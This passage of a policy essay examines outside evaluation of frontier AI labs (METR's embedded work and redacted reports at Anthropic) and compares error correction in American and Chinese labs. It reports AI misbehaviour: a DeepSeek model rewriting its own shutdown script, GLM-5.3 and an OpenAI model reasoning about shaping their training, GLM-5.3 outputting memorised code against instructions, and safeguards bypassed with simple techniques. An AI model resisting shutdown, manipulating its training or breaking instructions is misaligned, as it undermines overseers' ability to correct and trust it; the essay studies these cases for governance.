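The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different question. Access was decisive, and seeing the model's early layers, the first stages of its internal processing, helped most. In the third task, the probe had to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing the first layer was crucial, while extra queries and computing power helped modestly. When the probe hadn't been trained on that kind of lie, more computing power still helped, but more access didn't always help.

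Goyal and colleagues conclude that, for some audits, a lab that won't show a model's internals could let the auditor run many more queries instead and the audit would be just as good. But the cheating result suggests that labs shouldn't be able to make this trade when part of the auditor's job is to check the lab's honesty.

The experiments are a limited guide to frontier labs. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and a frontier model might well lie in unfamiliar ways. The study also measures only what an auditor can learn about a model. To find out who approved a training run, she would need to see records and talk to people. Goyal and colleagues note that in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

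### The promise of a free hand

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave embedded evaluators the central job of confirming that labs were taking enough time to align and safeguard their models. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

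Outside evaluators would check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators immediately, without waiting for rivals, and called on governments to require the same of every frontier lab. He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

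Experts outside the labs thought the promise needed conditions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She objected to talk of "verifying" safety claims because labs' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify. She thought evaluators should instead behave like scientists, who form hypotheses, gather evidence and show it to everyone.

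She gave three reasons. Labs mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, so detailed reports would let one lab copy what works at another. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than lab employees from faster AI development, could join the debate over safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to pick a friendly one.

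Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Without that expertise, an evaluator with full access may not know what to look for.

### What the labs asked for in private

The negotiations differed from the announcements. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

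The second idea has a drawback, because an evaluator who had seen two labs could tell whether one was unusually careless, which is among the most useful things she could know. The first idea could discourage a worried engineer from talking to her.

Both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to The Next Web's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all its work. It said evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and sign off on new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators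 could say when it had made large cuts.

These answers narrow the dispute but leave Anthropic with a good deal of control. It keeps the most control over new firms, which have no reputation for standing up to labs and are the most likely to accept heavy edits.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. This gives METR much less freedom from editorial control than Amodei had described, though he had promised that freedom only for key findings.

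The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic writes that an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the lab it evaluates.

### METR and the risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of what these arrangements produce, and they began before any evaluator was based at the company. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk from agents used inside frontier labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including models not available to customers, and to the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported no important redactions beyond those it flagged in the text.

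In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and found the case inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation supported it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

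METR published two versions of this review, one covering the report as METR first received it and one allowing for changes it expected Anthropic to make in response. In this small but complete case of error correction, an outsider found mistakes, told the public, argued the point, and apparently got the lab to agree to changes. However, the mistakes were in a document, and Anthropic gave up very little by correcting them.

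The next review went further into what the lab does about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, makes its case in eight claims. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways that testing has missed. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

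Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. As a best guess, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July. But they credited this mainly to the models not being capable enough, and less to alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

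A model that is safe because its abilities are limited becomes less safe as it improves. The headline therefore offers only temporary reassurance, though a reader could easily take it as approval.

The review was also light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor edits after hearing from the company but changed no conclusions. Even with this limited access, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders with only the public version would have formed too favourable a view without any way of knowing it.

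### Twice as fast

METR's largest project at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model, according to METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The employee-like access began only two weeks before they finished, so the project was at best a partial test of that access.

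On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

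METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore check some findings much more thoroughly than others.

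| Finding | What a reader can check | What takes trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has roughly doubled | The published scores, and whether another analysis changes the result | That the scores for unreleased models are right |
| AI caused most of the speed-up | Parts of METR's reasoning | Internal data and interviews |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration in the next year | Very little | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |
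| Anthropic's August report understated the speed-up | The passages METR disclosed from the private version | The rest of the private version |

The scores for unreleased models matter most in the first row. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is hard to believe once the internal models are included. Critics can therefore redo METR's arithmetic, but they can't test the internal models' scores, which decide the question.

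The third finding is the weakest for a public argument, although it may be the most important. If something will soon slow the acceleration, governments have more time than the doubled pace suggests. METR saw evidence about this that readers didn't. It warns that much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have read the same evidence differently, and Cotra's standard was meant mainly to allow that.

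The last row shows what access can achieve. Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

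The public statement was accurate but incomplete. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so readers got a firmer impression than Anthropic itself had, and they could not have discovered this from the public report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate document published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic appears to have corrected itself after outside criticism, though it may have been planning the announcement anyway. By citing future models, it also avoided conceding that METR was right about the July ones.

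Even if METR prompted the change, it took a while. METR's review discussed models as they stood on 15 July and came out 113 days later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously made in more than seven months.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who can send it home

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so they can also refuse one. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute in the same month that Amodei promised to give evaluators access. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a bank can't turn away one examiner because it prefers another.

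METR took no payment for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mostly to analyse data. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and free use. This is less of a conflict than a fee, since METR can't pay salaries with it. But computing power is one of the three resources that Goyal and colleagues found an audit needs, and a lab that supplies it can also withdraw it. Accenture has a greater conflict because Anthropic pays it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better.

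Personal ties are harder to measure. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to step aside. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

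METR's published record is some evidence that it hasn't been captured, since a captured evaluator would probably have been less critical. METR called one risk report inadequate in May and another in October, and then said that Anthropic had plausibly missed its own warning threshold. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which suggests that the evidence changed their minds. But METR's staff admitted after the Hugging Face investigation that worry about scaring off other labs had affected some of their drafting, and readers can't see what evaluators leave out because of such worries.

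SE Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR could tell Anthropic that its safety case was inadequate, and Anthropic could keep using the models without breaking any agreement. None of METR's reviews gave it the power to pause a training run or an internal deployment. METR can make a decision embarrassing, which sometimes influences a company that markets itself as careful but would have less effect on a lab that doesn't mind the embarrassment.

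*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several protections against capture. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop labs from seeking out the auditor with the most lenient terms. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts.

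Such a body would make evaluators answer to someone other than the lab. A METR reviewer who softened a finding would risk her accreditation, and a lab that dismissed a tough auditor would have to hire another who worked to the same standard. It still wouldn't let anyone stop a model. It would also need people who understand frontier research well enough to judge the auditors and who don't already work for labs or auditors, and there can't be many of them.

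### The case for redaction

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. If the evidence shows which uses of AI speed up research most, publishing it could help every other lab speed up its research, including careless ones. Someone who wants AI to slow down has some reason to approve of the redactions.

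But the same cut also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it served. Reuters' sources pointed out that what a lab considers its crucial intellectual property often overlaps with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. This is especially true of self-improvement. For example, a figure showing that AI had doubled the productivity of pretraining research would alarm a regulator for the same reason it would be valuable to a competitor.

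METR's arrangement does fairly well on Thompson's test, which requires openness about the rules of secrecy. Readers know who made the redactions, the reason given, and roughly which evidence is missing. The arrangement does worse on the right to challenge, because METR had no neutral party to appeal to when it thought a redaction went too far, and it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

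Someone other than Anthropic could read the full version. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving unredacted reports to a lab's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer cuts but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He wants Congress to obtain the complete text. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorses her proposal. A committee could then see the evidence on bottlenecks and ask METR's staff under oath whether any of Anthropic's cuts had made the published report misleading.

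## Whether corporate secrecy cancels the advantage over autocracies

The free-inquiry argument only requires democracies to correct AI labs' mistakes better than autocracies do, so it can hold even if democracies do this badly. At the frontier, the relevant autocracy is China. Most leading Chinese labs let anyone download their models, while the leading American labs mostly don't. This makes the democracies' advantage less clear than it would be if Chinese labs were as secretive as American ones and nobody could challenge them.

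| Question | Leading American labs | Leading Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| What do they publish about methods? | Little about architecture, data or training | Often a detailed technical report, but not the training data |
| Can outsiders download the best models? | Rarely | Usually |
| What can the state see? | What labs volunteer, plus what subpoenas and a few laws require | What regulators ask for |
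| Who can expose and contest a decision? | Reporters, courts, opposition politicians, state governments | Researchers and private litigants, within limits the Communist Party sets |

### Methods and weights

Most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights, as Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission. Some also explain their methods. In February, Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, published *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on its flagship model. The report gives the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and describes how engineers reorganised reinforcement learning to keep the chips busy. OpenAI stopped publishing this much about its flagship models years ago.

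Chinese labs aren't always open, though. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August on the same base model as its predecessor and credited the improvement to later training, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The company outlined that training but didn't disclose the data, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba withheld the weights of the best version of Qwen 3.6, then resumed releasing its top models' weights with Qwen 3.8.

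Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, give several reasons why China favours open weights, none of which is a belief in public criticism. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Open release lets developers abroad improve Chinese models for free, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. A Zhipu product director said Americans wouldn't trust the company's paid service if it weren't open. A researcher can use weights she has already downloaded whatever China's motives are, but those motives affect how long she can count on new releases.

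### What Chinese officials can see

Chinese regulators have more formal power to question a lab than any US federal agency has. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can require the company to explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Its list of unacceptable answers begins with content that violates "socialist core values".

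Chinese reviewers look hard for political content, but that doesn't test whether a model evades its monitors. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they don't cover most internal deployment. A ministry could probably learn more by asking, since few Chinese companies would refuse.

No Chinese law yet requires a security review before a lab publishes weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the government could stop a release, and infers that it has found the risks acceptable so far. This may change. At a roundtable held in May by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of regulation. Companies would file ordinary open models with the government, submit frontier ones to a security assessment and export controls,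 and mostly keep closed those that bear on national security.

In July China's Commerce Ministry was reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the best models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests Beijing wants the kind of control Washington has acquired over models like Mythos. On 3 November China's planning agency said it was speeding up AI legislation that would set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). It is unclear whether the public would see these disclosures.

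DeepSeek has already adopted tiers of its own, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes. The company will compare each new model with the best open and closed ones on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, and loss of control:

- If the model is weaker than the best open one, DeepSeek can release it.
- If it matches or beats the best open one, DeepSeek must do further analysis, reduce the risks and get internal approval.
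- If it reaches the global frontier in any of the four areas, DeepSeek must also document a safe margin below its red lines.

This is a sensible policy, but it has the same weakness as American safety frameworks. A committee inside the company approves the riskier releases, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of the margin.

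### Who can object

People in China criticise Chinese models in public. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, reported that one of DeepSeek's models had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. DeepSeek published its policy about a week later, too soon for the finding to have caused it. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared published weights, without needing Huawei's cooperation, and accused the company of basing a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it.

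Chinese people can also sue AI companies. A recent opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI liable only if they were at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The official commentary adds that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, so the standard resembles the one in American negligence law.

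Contesting a decision that the Chinese government supports is much harder. Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, and the United States 57th. No opposition party can campaign on an AI accident and win power. The courts answer to the Communist Party, and in 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. Webster describes several layers of identity checks and surveillance on the platforms that reach many Chinese people, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who organised a campaign.

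Leaking may also become more dangerous. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that officials at this summer's meetings with AI companies raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. A Chinese engineer who took documents to a reporter could be risking prison, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo risked his shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit terms.

In the United States this year, a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, and a non-profit's lawsuit forced the White House to list the AI records it was withholding. In both cases a private organisation used the courts against the national government. This has no obvious equivalent in China, and it is where the two systems differ most.

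### What outsiders learned about GLM-5.3

On 15 October Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, published a finding about GLM-5.3 that Z.ai hadn't announced. While reading transcripts from their standard tests, Højmark and Newman noticed the model reasoning about its own training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). It sometimes considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to provoke the behaviour.

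Update-aware reasoning is a model's reasoning about how its actions affect its training. It matters because a model with this ability could protect a bad goal by behaving well during training, so that training left the goal alone, and then pursue it after release. The model couldn't plan this without such reasoning. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting.

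The evidence came from Apollo's own tests of the finished model, which examined its behaviour and written reasoning. Anyone who can run the model can produce such evidence, and by October anyone with enough hardware could download and run GLM-5.3. A sceptic can therefore repeat the tests and read all of the reasoning. By contrast, METR needed the labs' permission to read their models' raw reasoning, and after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI limited how much of it METR could quote.

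Other testers didn't need an invitation either. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular on the officially released version. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The model was told not to output code it had memorised, but it repeatedly did so and got the right answers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Their results call for some caution because they work for Anthropic, a competitor, but others can check them.

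America's CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.3. The White House's review framework couldn't have required one, because it relies on developers volunteering closed models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). So a rival, a foreign government and two private testers all scrutinized Z.ai's model within about two months of its launch. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to decline a British review of its latest model.

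None of these testers could see how Z.ai produced the behaviour they found. Højmark and Newman's "best guess" is that update-aware reasoning grew out of the model's habit of working out how a task would be graded during reinforcement learning. Checking this would require searching transcripts from the training run, which the released weights don't contain. The weights also don't show whether anyone at Z.ai noticed the reasoning before release, or what managers decided if anyone did. Højmark and Newman want outsiders to study models throughout training, and they urge developers who find such reasoning to disclose it.

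OpenAI did disclose evidence from the training stage that Apollo couldn't access. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes the same kind of thinking in a model during reinforcement learning, including cases where the model generated requests for its output to be left out of training. But OpenAI chose the examples, and outsiders can't run the model to see how typical they are. Critics can test Z.ai's model, but they don't know its history.

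### How much of the advantage is left

The four steps of error correction help here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every step succeeds 80% of the time, except that American secrecy cuts disclosure to 20% and Chinese repression cuts contest to 20%. For a fault that anyone can find in published weights, the chances of correction are

American lab: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10

Chinese lab: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10

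so secrecy could cancel the advantage completely. But if the mistake is a bad decision that leaves no trace in the weights, Chinese disclosure falls to 20% as well, and the chance of correction drops to about 3%.

The argument that corporate secrecy cancels democracies' advantage over autocracies is reasonable for finished models, where Chinese labs come closer to the open science that Merton and Popper described. It is much weaker for decisions about internal deployment, incidents and safety rules, because Chinese labs also publish little about those and Chinese critics have fewer ways to force disclosure.

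A more moderate view is that democracies keep their advantage because corporate secrets can still be exposed. The American record supports this, although the exposures often came late and some changed nothing. China may also benefit from these exposures. Webster reports a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading open Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones. Several Chinese experts told him that the Americans would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which gives Chinese officials time to learn from the response. But they can learn only from incidents that become public, so if American labs keep an incident secret, both countries could miss the warning.

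Others would say that the advantage was always the power to contest, not open science. This is wrong as history, since Merton and Popper both cared a great deal about open science, but it is more plausible as a claim about what matters most. If China closed its models next month, or the American labs opened theirs, American critics could still sue their government and vote against it, and Chinese critics still could not. The power to contest is less useful, though, to people who don't know what happened. California's attorney general could sue OpenAI over the break-ins because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made them public.

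The moderate view seems to fit the evidence best, provided that people who hold it don't assume that every institution that could expose a mistake will.

### Whether protecting the lead defeats its purpose

Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If that requires secrecy, the free-inquiry argument has a problem:

1. Democracies should lead because they correct their mistakes better.
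2. To stay ahead, their labs must hide their work from China.
3. Whatever they hide from China, they also hide from their own citizens.
4. So the more they hide, the less reason the first point gives for wanting them to lead.

The objection doesn't rule out other reasons for wanting democracies to lead in AI. Someone who fears what an autocracy would do with powerful AI to its own people or its neighbours can still want democracies to stay ahead, even if their labs are completely secretive. But she can no longer say that democracies will handle the technology better because they are open.

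The second step is too broad. Much of the American lead comes from chips, and governments can protect that part of the lead through published export controls. OpenAI's June blueprint calls leadership in advanced computing a "frontier safety strategy" and asks for stronger controls. Secrecy about methods is less certain to help. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes Chinese labs' ability to stay near the frontier largely to their faster release cycle, and they have stayed near it with far less computing power. Perhaps they would have caught up entirely if American labs had published more, but nobody can observe that.

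Labs also hide things from each other, which doesn't help democracies keep their lead over autocracies. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to keep information from "other AI developers", several of which are American. A company is entitled to protect its position against OpenAI or Google, but it can't justify that secrecy by citing competition with China.

Labs can limit secrecy to information that would help competitors. A Chinese engineer would learn a lot from OpenAI's training code but almost nothing useful from the fact that staff let a hacking test continue on 27 June, which is what the public needed to know. Publishing that decision while withholding the code would reduce the United States' lead only slightly, if at all.

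Withholding a model can also be temporary. Z.ai itself held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks for safety testing. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That restriction was useful, but there was much less left to protect five months later, when Fasano and colleagues were writing about a Chinese model with similar abilities.

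If Chinese labs are about six months behind, a lab could commit to publishing most of its withheld safety evidence after six months, unless it could show a particular item was still dangerous. The evidence Anthropic cut from METR's November report would then come out around May 2027. That would let critics judge the lab's past decisions, but far too late to prevent something like the Hugging Face break-in. During the delay, someone outside the lab would need to read the evidence in confidence and have the power to act on it.

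The objection is strongest for self-improvement. A method that lets AI speed up AI research may be worth more to China than any chip. Publishing it could give away the lead, so outside the lab, it might be safe to show it only to a few officials and legislators. That would closely resemble the Chinese arrangement, in which officials can know and the public can't, except that members of the opposition could also see the method, and voters could remove officials who had known about it and done nothing.
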